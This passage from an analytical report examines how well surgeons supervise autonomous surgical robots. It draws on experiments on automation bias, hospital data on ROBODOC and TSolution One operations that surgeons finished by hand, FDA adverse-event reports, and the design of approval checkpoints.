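Yee and colleagues also used a simulator to measure how much the choice of phase matters. An attempt succeeded if the robot lifted the appendix and closed its jaws on the right tissue without pushing dangerously hard against its entry port. The robot succeeded in 13 of 16 attempts when it received the correct phase. It succeeded in only 4 of 16 when the phase came from software trained on video of real operations, and in 6 of 16 when the software was trained on the simulator's own images.

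This comes close to comparing the same robot with and without a supervisor's decisions, and the difference is large. But the correct phase came from the simulator, so the comparison shows the benefit of a supervisor who is never wrong. A real surgeon would help less, by an unknown amount, although recognising the phase of an appendix removal is probably easy for someone who has done many.

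## Whether surgeons notice a machine's mistakes

A real surgeon, unlike the simulator in the rabbit study, has to judge whether the machine is right, often from the same image the machine used. A 2026 experiment by Morais, Filicori and colleagues, published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, comes close to measuring how well surgeons do this.

### Nineteen surgeons and 71 wrong incision lines

In the controlled two-phase experiment, 19 surgeons accepted or rejected mock overlays marking where to cut on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. The overlays were made to look like an AI system's suggestions. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary of the paper, the surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, they decided correctly 65.4% of the time.

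Those percentages are consistent with a total of 231 judgements, 160 of them on correct overlays, so about 31% of the overlays were wrong. Accepting every overlay would have been right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for the surgeons' own judgements. This comparison somewhat understates the surgeons' performance because it counts every rejection of a correct overlay as an error. In an operation, a surgeon who rejects one good incision line may well choose another good one.

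In the terms of the error model, the surgeons' detection rate was 39.4% and their rate of unneeded interventions was 23.1%. They did reject wrong overlays more often than correct ones, but not by much. Psychologists measure this ability with d-prime, which describes how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart, however readily that person objects:

d-prime = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

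The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For these surgeons, *z*(39.4%) is −0.27 and *z*(23.1%) is −0.74, which gives a d-prime of about 0.47.

Someone who is guessing has a d-prime of 0. A surgeon with a d-prime of 0.47 who saw a correct and a wrong overlay side by side would be expected to pick out the wrong one about 63% of the time. The imaginary surgeon in the worked example, who noticed 80% of errors and intervened in 5% of the steps the robot had right, has a d-prime of about 2.5. Because the experiment is small, the true value for surgeons like these could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the range is wider if a few surgeons or a few difficult frames account for most of the mistakes.

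The surgeons would not have done much better just by being more suspicious. To catch 80% of the wrong overlays with the same d-prime, they would have had to reject about 65% of the correct ones.

As an illustration, suppose that a surgeon with these two rates supervised a robot, and that the other values in the worked example stayed the same (nine in ten corrections work, and one in ten unneeded interventions causes an error). The break-even error rate would be:

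(0.231 × 0.1) / (0.394 × 0.9 + 0.231 × 0.1) ≈ 6%

Supervision would then help only if the robot got more than about 6% of its steps wrong, compared with 0.7% in the original example. With this supervisor, the robot that erred in 5% of steps would err in 5.4%, and the one that erred in 0.5% would err in 2.6%. A robot that erred as often as STAR would still benefit. But if only one unneeded intervention in 100 caused an error, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.65%, so a surgeon who is bad at spotting errors but careful after objecting could still be useful.

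### Still pictures of a moving operation

The surgeons had no patient and no moving robot to watch, so 39.4% is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate in real operations. It could be too low, because during an operation a surgeon can move the camera or pull on the tissue to see what shifts, and has already watched the dissection up to that point.

It could also be too high. The experimenters asked the surgeons to consider each overlay, whereas a supervisor has to notice an error without a prompt, while the robot is already acting on it. Almost a third of the overlays were wrong, and people usually object less when errors are rare.

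Tests on prepared images can leave out the effect of who takes the images. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which twenty operators did ultrasound scans of the same five patients with the help of software. Their biopsy recommendations were correct 69.8% of the time before they saw the software's output and 69.2% afterwards. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who was scanning. A surgical robot's view also depends on how someone has placed the camera and stretched the tissue, so its error rate may vary between surgical teams.

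### Trusting the machine or misreading the picture

The title of the surgical experiment attributes the result to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should lead them to reject it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

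*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. A surgeon makes the first kind of error by approving a wrong incision line, and the second by letting a robot clip the wrong duct because it gave no alert.

But accepting a wrong overlay doesn't prove bias, because the surgeon might have chosen the same wrong line without it. Researchers need to know what the same person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, once alone and once with AI support. The experiment counted a case as automation bias only if wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, and the rate was 7%. The software improved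 the estimates overall. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

The surgeons' 60.6% is consistent with the 7% because it also includes everyone who would have been wrong anyway. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also found a fairly modest effect in a test on X-rays. Wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

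Some of the evidence for automation bias also comes from people with little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with signs of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work. Surgeons judging gallbladder frames are experts too, but a wrong answer on a still image has no consequences for them.

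Surgeons can also accept a wrong answer because it sounds right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated chatbots' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios, then saw an expert's answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% the other way. On balance, their first ratings had been too generous, and a second opinion independent of the chatbots partly corrected them.

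The outcome for the patient is the same whether the surgeon trusted the machine too much or misread the anatomy independently, but the cause affects what could help. Presenting the robot's plan differently might reduce undue trust, whereas a surgeon who can't tell the ducts apart in the image needs better information.

### Whether experience protects

The claim about supervised autonomy is specifically about experienced surgeons, but the published totals for the overlay experiment combine all 19 surgeons, so they can't show whether the senior ones did better. Radiology has the clearest comparisons by seniority.

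Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on breast X-rays in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the details. The radiologists assigned each image a standard category (BI-RADS) after seeing a simulated suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

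The last column of this table is calculated from the shares of correct and wrong suggestions in each experiment. The table includes the surgeons for comparison, although they had the easier task of choosing between accepting and rejecting.

| | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
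| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Surgeons judging incision overlays | 76.9% | 39.4% | 65% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got fewer than half of those cases right. Accepting all of the system's suggestions would have given a score of 70%. Only the very experienced group scored higher than that, by about one percentage point.

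The experiment probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. Correct suggestions presumably helped the radiologists reach 80%, so their unaided accuracy may have been lower. In that case, a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy by less than the results imply. Sánchez adds that a system in clinical use would err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for anyone.

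A smaller experiment did include unaided reading, and its most senior participants did much better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine radiologists found aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

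Without the software, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of those places. With it, they were certain in only seven. The count for the middle group fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The count for the three most experienced radiologists was 19 both times.

This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because each group had only three people. The inexperienced radiologists, whom the software misled most, also gained the most from it when it was right. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its help.

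Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. A surgeon could feel similar pressure not to overrule a robot. If so, a low rate of intervention wouldn't show that surgeons had failed to notice the robot's errors.

Other results also suggest that less experienced people rely more on the software. Wrong feedback on X-rays lowered students' scores by 9.6 percentage points, twice the average drop for all participants. Aubreville found that pathologists with more professional experience depended less on the software, although those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, concludes that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output.

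*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice from a system even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

General training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model suggestions with deliberate, serious errors in three of six written cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no comparison group without the course, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

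Experience in reading the image therefore seems to raise the detection rate, but the mammography result is still far from the 80% in the worked example. Radiologists also spend their careers making the kind of judgement these experiments tested. A surgeon supervising a robot may also need to know how that robot tends to fail, as in the tunnel experiment. Hardly anyone can yet have much experience of how a robot fails when it has operated on only a few animals or organs.

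### Where people look when the machine is silent

All the software's errors in the aneurysm experiment were false alarms, which a radiologist can dismiss by looking closely at the marked spot. When a machine overlooks something, there is no mark to check, and a surgeon watching a robot approach the wrong duct may likewise have nothing to point out the error.

Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of this kind of error. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Without prompts, the readers typically found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed, but only 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the prompts.

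So part of the problem was that readers didn't look properly at the cancer. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many errors, but the drop was large. If a supervising surgeon were similarly reassured when a robot gave no warning, a detection rate measured without the robot's cues would be far too optimistic.

People also tend to look for less time when software helps them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. Readers became 28% better at clearing healthy women but 7% worse at finding cancers. In the aneurysm experiment, software also cut reading times, by 19 to 28% depending on the group, and the most experienced radiologists showed no measurable loss of accuracy. But that experiment was designed around false alarms, and many of its readers said they trusted the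 software not to miss much.

These readers could also take as long as they liked. Even the hurried ones averaged 13 seconds per examination, while the supervisor of the kidney robot had about three seconds to react after a bad cut began. A surgeon looking at another part of the screen would have to find the error and stop the robot in that time. This is a strong argument for asking the surgeon to check before the cut, when there is time to look properly.

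### A person and a machine against the machine alone

Automation bias is only one way a person can affect a machine's results, so it is more useful to compare the two together with the machine alone. The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses appeared in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to worsen the result when the AI was better.

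That pattern resembles the one in the error model, where the same surgeon reduces a poor robot's errors but increases a good one's. The average doesn't transfer directly to surgery, because few participants in these experiments were watching a machine act and ready to stop it. A human and a machine together can also do worse than the better of the two and still do better than the machine alone, which is all that supervision has to achieve.

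Sánchez describes a medical trial in which doctors gained almost nothing from access to a language model that outperformed them. Fifty doctors worked through six complex written diagnostic cases, some of them using GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the model helped so little, but the researchers suggest that some doctors dismissed correct advice that went against their first impression. A surgeon who did the same while supervising a robot would be intervening unnecessarily. However, the doctors were consulting the model, not supervising it, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

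Breast screening provides the strongest case for combining human and machine judgment. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each examination without AI, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial showed that radiologists can do better with AI than without it. But no group had its examinations read by the software alone, so the trial does not show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught.

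Sánchez suggests that AI helped in screening but not in diagnosis because its screening output is easier for a person to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping* that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify.

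If the explanation is right, it weakens the claim that a supervising surgeon reduces decision errors. Supervisors would be best at catching execution errors and worst at catching the decision errors that make people want a surgeon in charge. A supervisor can see at a glance that STAR's needle has missed the edge of the bowel, but checking that a tube is the cystic duct may require more dissection or an X-ray, which the surgeon can also misread.

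### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A surgeon who is good at noticing errors today may get worse at it after years of watching a machine operate. *The digital scalpel* asks whether surgeons will lose the ability to identify anatomy if AI always does it for them. The best-known evidence that a similar loss of skill can happen comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination.

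Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software. According to Sánchez, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

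Something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Nobody randomised the patients or the periods, and Sánchez lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer trends as possible causes. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, a Czech news report, gives the detection rate with the software in use as 25.3%. That is also below the original 28.4%, even though software of this kind raised the rate by 9 to 14 percentage points in two randomised trials. Either the doctors' skill had fallen sharply within months, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would also account for some of the drop in the unassisted examinations.

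The colonoscopy doctors also still did the procedure themselves, and the software only flagged things for them. A surgeon who supervises an autonomous robot stops handling the instruments and making many of the moment-to-moment choices, so any loss of skill could be greater. That loss would make a takeover less likely to succeed, and the surgeon might also notice fewer of the robot's mistakes.

The problem may be worse for surgeons still in training than for those who already have the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that trainees who receive constant step-by-step prompts can complete an operation without gaining a lasting understanding of the anatomy or of what to do when something fails. It proposes testing whether they still perform well without the prompts. Today's supervisors learned to recognise a cystic duct by dissecting hundreds of them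 by hand. If robots take over most of that work, the next generation will have fewer chances to gain the experience that the claim assumes supervisors have.

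## What hospital records show about robots that work under a surgeon's watch

Surgeons have supervised robots operating on patients since 1992, when a bone-milling robot called ROBODOC began cutting cavities in thigh bones for hip implants. Several teams have published how often surgeons had to finish the job by hand, but the robots in these studies make very few decisions.

### What the machine decides and what the surgeon decides

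In December 2023, Lee and colleagues searched 37,981 FDA records and found 49 surgical robots with clearances since 2015. They put 42 (86%) at level 1, where the surgeon controls the instruments throughout, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3, and none higher. Nobody appears to have published an updated count. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still uses these percentages in 2026, but gives suturing as an example of a level 3 robot's abilities. The three level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found are used to mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair.

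The table shows how the work is divided for four kinds of robot that act by themselves on patients.

| Robot | The surgeon's decisions | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC and its successor, TSolution One (bone milling) | Size, position and angle of the implant; when to start and stop | Checks its position and reach, then cuts along a fixed path |
| AquaBeam (prostate surgery) | Which tissue to remove, using a camera and ultrasound | Moves the waterjet over the mapped area |
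| ARTAS (hair harvesting) | Whether to go ahead with the proposed harvest | Analyses each follicle, chooses the angle of approach and adjusts when the patient moves |
| CyberKnife (radiosurgery) | Changes to the plan and its approval | Proposes how to aim the beams, then delivers the dose |

ARTAS probably makes the most choices during the procedure, but the patient may lose only a few hairs to a wrong one. A wrong decision by CyberKnife could do much more harm, and the supervisor can't see the radiation. In radiosurgery, as Gumbs and colleagues describe it, the machine delivers a dose planned in advance while a clinician supervises, so the best chance to catch a wrong decision is before treatment starts.

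In bone milling, even the plan is largely human work, although Lee and colleagues credit TSolution One with generating a plan for each patient. In the robot's US trial, the manufacturer drafted the plan from the surgeon's usual preferences, and the surgeon checked and approved it. Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, describe surgeons in Singapore planning the operation on a workstation in 15 to 20 minutes.

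For a knee replacement, the surgeon then pins the leg to the robot and touches about 70 points on the bones with a probe. This step, called registration, lets the software match the real knee to the scan. The robot rejects the points if they don't fit the scan, and checks that its arm can reach everything it has to cut. It stops milling if the bone moves.

Liow and colleagues point out that the robot can't tell one tissue from another. If a tendon lies in the cutter's path, the surgeon has to move the tendon or stop the robot.

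The surgeon can see tissue that the robot can't detect, so is less likely to share the robot's mistakes than a supervisor who relies on the robot's camera.

### Operations that surgeons finished by hand

*A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes the first 100 knee replacements with ROBODOC, done in Frankfurt. Surgeons converted five of them to manual operations. Nogalo, Meena and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 studies in *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* and found three more that reported abandoned robotic operations. One of the three used CASPAR, another bone-milling robot. For hips, the main source is a randomised trial by Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), which compared ROBODOC with surgeons working by hand. *Evidence for robots*, a later review, attributes that trial's conversions to system failure.

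| Operations | Robot did not finish | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| First ROBODOC knees, Frankfurt | 5 of 100 (5%) | Technical problems |
| CASPAR knees | 1 of 70 (1%) | Defective registration marker |
| ROBODOC hips and knees, Chun and colleagues | 22 of 100 (22%) | Several; ten came after milling began |
| ROBODOC knees, Singapore | 3 of 31 (10%) | One motor error; two problems with reaching the tibia (shin bone) |
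| ROBODOC hips, Honl and colleagues | 13 of 74 (18%) | System failure |
| TSolution One knees, US trial | 8 of 115 (7%) | Two failed reach checks; one accidental shut-off; five unspecified |

Overall, the robots failed to finish 52 of 490 operations, or about one in ten. The rates aren't strictly comparable because Chun and colleagues counted every planned operation, including two they abandoned during planning and five they abandoned after the anaesthetic but before the first incision. Without those seven, their failure rate would be 15 of 93, or 16%.

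The team's rate of abandoned operations may have been much higher for knees alone. Of the 22 abandoned operations, 21 were on knees, and Nogalo and colleagues list 62 knees in the study. If the other 38 operations were on hips, the team abandoned about a third of its knee replacements.

### Whether the machine or the surgeon stopped

The stated reasons suggest that surgeons rarely stopped the robot because it was about to do something wrong. If so, these figures offer little support for the claim about supervision. In Singapore, the robot's motor failed in one operation, and it had workspace errors in two. Liow and colleagues explain that such errors occur when the robot detects that the knee is out of its reach. The surgeon then decides what to do.

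Accounts of the US trial show how easily a surgeon's decision to take over can be confused with a stop by the robot. The investigators write that surgeons switched to ordinary instruments at their own discretion in all eight cases. But two of the switches followed failed checks by the robot, and another followed an accidental shut-off. In those three cases, the surgeon chose to finish by hand only after the robot had stopped or would not start.

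*Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* explains in more detail why ten robotic operations were abandoned in patients whose joints had been damaged by repeated bleeding. In six, registration failed because the bone was so deformed that the points the surgeon was supposed to touch no longer existed. In the other four, the patellar tendon, which runs from the kneecap to the shin, interfered with the milling.

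Those four are the cases where a surgeon most likely prevented harm, because the robot can't recognise a tendon. But it isn't clear whether the surgeons stopped the robot before or after the cutter touched the tendon.

These ten operations bring the total to 17 when added to the CASPAR, Singapore and US cases with a stated reason. Twelve were due to a hardware fault or a problem with registration or reach, four to the tendon, and one to the accidental shut-off. No surgeon in these cases overruled the robot's choice of where to cut, which is unsurprising because the surgeon had approved it beforehand.

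Counts of abandoned operations also leave out the most useful interventions. A surgeon who pauses the cutter, moves a tendon out of the way and restarts the robot may have prevented a serious injury, but the operation still counts as completed by the robot. The supervisor's contribution could therefore be much larger than these figures suggest.

### Injuries that happened under supervision

Supervising surgeons didn't prevent every injury. In one series of ROBODOC hip replacements, the milling tool damaged the rim of one patient's hip socket and cut into another patient's greater trochanter, a bony knob at the top of the thigh bone. Nogalo and colleagues cite a trial of 32 robotic knee replacements with five injuries, including a torn patellar tendon and a damaged nerve. They also cite a trial in which two of 50 patients had abrasions of the patellar tendon.

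Those two trials had seven injuries in 82 operations, or 8.5%. This is probably far too high as an estimate for milling robots in general, because Nogalo and colleagues calculated injury rates only from studies that reported injuries. Their largest trial, with 975 robotic knees, isn't included in that calculation. If it had no such injuries, adding it would lower the rate to about 0.7%.

Some of the seven injuries may also have had causes other than the cutter. A kneecap can fracture after any knee replacement, and surgeons damage tendons with ordinary saws too. Still, protecting the soft tissue is the supervisor's clearest responsibility in these operations, and the tendon injuries suggest that surgeons sometimes fail to do it even when they know what to watch for.

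Surgical teams can also make new kinds of mistakes when they supervise a robot. The robot in the US trial needed small metal tacks in the bone to find its position again if the leg moved. According to Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, a copy of the manufacturer's summary for the FDA, the team left two tacks in one patient. This mistake could not have happened in an ordinary knee replacement. The patient didn't need another operation and was doing well a year later.

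### Taking over when the bone is half cut

A surgeon can take over more easily before the robot has cut anything. Of the 22 abandoned operations that Chun and colleagues reported, ten had already reached the milling stage. In the US trial, five of the eight takeovers came after the robot had finished cutting the femur (thigh bone), and in two of those it had also cut part of the tibia (shin bone). The surgeon then had to complete the work with different instruments.

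Liow and colleagues report that 3.2% of their robotic patients, or one of 31, needed early revision surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. The tibial part of the implant ended up too far to the outer side of the knee, and surgeons had to revise it 20 months later. The team abandoned the robot in only three operations, so one in three of those patients needed a revision.

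In the US trial, 15 of all 115 patients had a leg alignment that missed the plan by more than three degrees at three months, compared with 12 of the 107 in the "per protocol" group. If those 107 are the patients whose operations the robot finished, the alignment missed the plan by that much in three of the other eight (38%), compared with 11% of the patients whose operations it finished.

A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and the knees the robot could not finish may have been harder to operate on anyway. But both results suggest that surgeons who take over halfway through succeed less often than the 90% assumed in the error model's worked example. If so, abandoning the robot can itself harm a patient, and is best done before the first cut.

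### How the patients fared

Honl and colleagues' trial has the most worrying results for ROBODOC. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review, reports that 11 patients (18%) in the trial's robotic group dislocated their new hip, compared with three (4%) in the manual group. Nine patients in the robotic group (15%) and two in the manual group (3%) had revision surgery. Both differences were statistically significant.

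The percentages for the robotic group fit a total of 61 patients, which is the original 74 minus the 13 conversions. Excluding the operations in which the robot failed could make its results look better or worse, depending on how those patients fared. Even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the robotic group's dislocation rate would be 15%, about four times the manual group's.

In this trial, ROBODOC with a supervising surgeon did worse than surgeons operating by hand, although it might have done even worse unsupervised.

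Other results are more favorable to the robot. Three ROBODOC studies in the same review reported fractures of the thigh bone during manual operations, including one with five fractures in the manual group. In the Singapore knee trial, no patient in the robotic group had a leg more than three degrees out of line, compared with 19.4% of the manual group. Patients don't seem to benefit much from the straighter legs, though. Liow and colleagues found no significant difference in knee function after two years, although the robotic group scored better on some general measures of quality of life.

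The US trial of TSolution One had no manual group. Stulberg, Zadzilka and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and effective use of active robotics for TKA*, assessed the robot's safety using a predefined list of complications. According to Innolitics, the list had seven complications with a combined expected rate of 7.6%, and none of them occurred in the 115 patients. If the true rate had been 7.6%, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 9,000. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2.6%.

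This is good evidence that the supervised robot is reasonably safe in patients like these. The trial excluded people with severe deformities or earlier open surgery on the knee, so its patients probably had a lower risk of complications than average. The robot's manufacturer also funded the trial.

The trial's result on accuracy is less convincing, because its 13% rate of misalignment isn't directly comparable with the 32% in a review of 1,376 manual operations. The 32% is the share of legs that ended up more than three degrees from straight, whereas the 13% is the share that ended up more than three degrees from the surgeon's plan. In 40 of the 115 operations, the surgeon had planned to restore the patient's natural alignment, which needn't be straight.

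Measuring against the plan also hides decision errors. If a surgeon approves a badly chosen implant position and the robot reproduces it to the millimetre, the operation counts as a success in the trial.

### Whether an experienced supervisor did better

In two studies, surgeons using these robots became faster with experience but not more accurate. *Learning curve for active robotic total knee arthroplasty* (2021), which covers the US trial, reports that surgeons became faster over their first 10 to 20 operations, but leg alignment was no better in later operations than in the first three. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (2026) reports that operating times leveled off after 39 cases, while accuracy was high from the start and did not depend on experience or on changes in the surgical team.

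Practice supervising the robot therefore seems to save time without making the cut more accurate, as would be expected if accuracy comes mainly from the plan, the registration and the machine. This result doesn't show that any doctor could supervise the robot equally well, because the four surgeons who did most of the US operations were new to the robot but already experienced with knees, and each had spent at least ten years in joint replacement.

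The results also concern accuracy, the part of the job the robot does best. A surgeon's experience might matter much more for protecting a tendon or recognising a poor plan. Those skills would affect injury rates, but serious injuries are too rare to compare in studies of this size.

### What reports to the FDA leave out

A larger set of cases comes from MAUDE, the FDA's database of reported problems with medical devices. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyses 521 reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. In 71 of the reports, the surgeon switched to manual technique, and 77 described an injury to the patient. Of the 546 problems in the reports, 304 were hardware failures during the operation. The most common was a broken handle or platform used to drive the implant into place.

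The 521 reports cover only operations in which something went wrong. Surgeons stopped using the robot in 71 of these operations, or about one in seven, but the rate across all operations is unknown because the database doesn't record how many went smoothly. Those 71 cases could come from 1,000 operations, a rate of 7%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.07%.

Figures for a particular robot can also be hard to find. DeviceClearance's *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, an unofficial page based on FDA data, shows 11 deaths, 2,799 injuries and 11,105 malfunctions, but these totals cover every device with the same product code. DeviceClearance also warns that the reports are submissions to the FDA, not confirmed events.

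Many problems never reach the database because someone has to notice them, connect them with the device and file a report. A broken handle is obvious, but a surgeon who approves a slightly wrong implant position may never find out, or may regard it as a surgical mistake rather than a device fault. Decision errors are therefore probably more under-reported than hardware failures, so the large share of hardware failures in the hip reports is weak evidence of how often robots or their supervisors choose wrongly.

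The main problem is that a surgeon who stops a robot before it cuts a tendon has nothing to report, because the patient is unharmed and the device may have worked exactly as designed. Better reporting would not solve this. If reports fell from one year to the next, the cause could be a better robot, more attentive surgeons, fewer operations or less diligent reporting.

### Patient outcomes and robots that make decisions

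Battaglia and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2021 and found no study that evaluated how full or partial autonomy affects patients' outcomes. Their finding doesn't account for Honl and colleagues' randomised trial of ROBODOC, published 18 years earlier, probably because they were looking for work on automation in keyhole surgery and their search was not systematic. It therefore shouldn't be read as covering bone-milling robots such as ROBODOC.

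Clinical evidence still seems to be missing for robots that rely on AI to make decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* stated in 2026 that no one had clinically investigated autonomous surgical AI in human patients. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots in their review, including all three level 3 robots.

The ROBODOC and TSolution One trials can't show whether a supervising surgeon reduces decision errors, because those robots followed a plan that the surgeon had already approved and made no new choices about where to cut. None of the milling trials included a group without a supervising surgeon, and such a group would be very hard to justify in patients when the robot can't distinguish tendon from bone.

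## How to design the surgeon's supervising role

In the hospital studies, surgeons approved a plan once, before the first cut, and then mostly watched for soft tissue in the cutter's path. A robot that chooses its own next step needs a surgeon's judgement more often. Each extra check takes time and attention, so designers have to decide which of the robot's actions the surgeon should check and what the surgeon should see during each check.

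### Choosing a plan or approving one

STAR's operator chose between two plans, while the kidney robot's supervisor approved or rejected one at a time. Choosing seems to involve the surgeon more, because the surgeon has to compare the plans at least somewhat. But it helps only if the plans differ in a way that matters, and STAR's barely did. If a robot has mistaken the common duct for the cystic duct, every plan it offers will probably contain the same mistake.

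The kidney robot's supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times during 77 cuts, so supervisors don't necessarily approve a plan automatically when it is the only one offered. That supervisor could compare the software's picture of the kidney with the live image. An approval screen for a gallbladder robot should likewise show both the software's labels for the anatomy and the instrument's planned path, because a path to the wrong duct looks much like a path to the right one.

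Robots for bone and brain surgery often use a stricter form of approval. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho et al., 2026) reports that current systems largely keep the AI's recommendation separate from the robot's movement, so the surgeon has to turn the recommendation into a command before the robot acts on it. This is slower than pressing "approve", but harder to do without reading the recommendation.

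### Approval before anything irreversible

A designer could also require approval for every step. *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of STAR that works this way. It closes the top of the vagina after a surgeon has removed the uterus. The operator had to approve each movement to the tissue, each firing of the needle and each tightening of the thread. In four closures on artificial tissue, the operator repositioned the tool for about 2% of stitches, which is consistent with one stitch in 44. If the operator approved three steps per stitch, they gave about 130 approvals for one correction.

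Someone who presses the same approval button 130 times and is nearly always right to do so is in much the same position as a radiologist who rarely sees a cancer. The approvals also take time. In live pigs, supervision took up about ten minutes of each join STAR made.

The robot needed so little correction mainly because its planning had improved. The group's earlier planner chose a position for each stitch without turning the tool to suit the tissue, and 25% of its stitches needed help. The new planner also chooses the tool's angle, to fit the tissue between the jaws without hitting the sides. In a test without firing the needle, the tissue fitted at 35 of 36 positions (97%) with the new planner and 66% with the old one. Better planning leaves fewer errors for a supervisor to catch, but those that remain may be more unusual. The one stitch that needed help, for example, was at a fold in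 the tissue that the needle couldn't enter correctly.

A reasonable compromise is to require approval only before actions that a surgeon can't easily reverse. In SRT-H's part of a gallbladder removal, the surgeon would approve eight actions (six clips and two cuts), which is few enough to consider each one carefully.

### When the robot should ask

An approval is worth little if the tissue moves afterwards. In the bowel operations, STAR's software alerted the operator when a marker had moved more than 3 mm. Kam and colleagues instead tracked six landmarks and had the software make a new plan when their average shift exceeded 5 mm:

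average shift = (total distance moved by all the landmarks) / 6

An average can miss a large local movement. If five landmarks stay still, the sixth can move 30 mm before the average reaches the threshold. That may be acceptable for stitches that someone approves one by one. For a clip on a duct, the largest shift near the target would be a safer measure.

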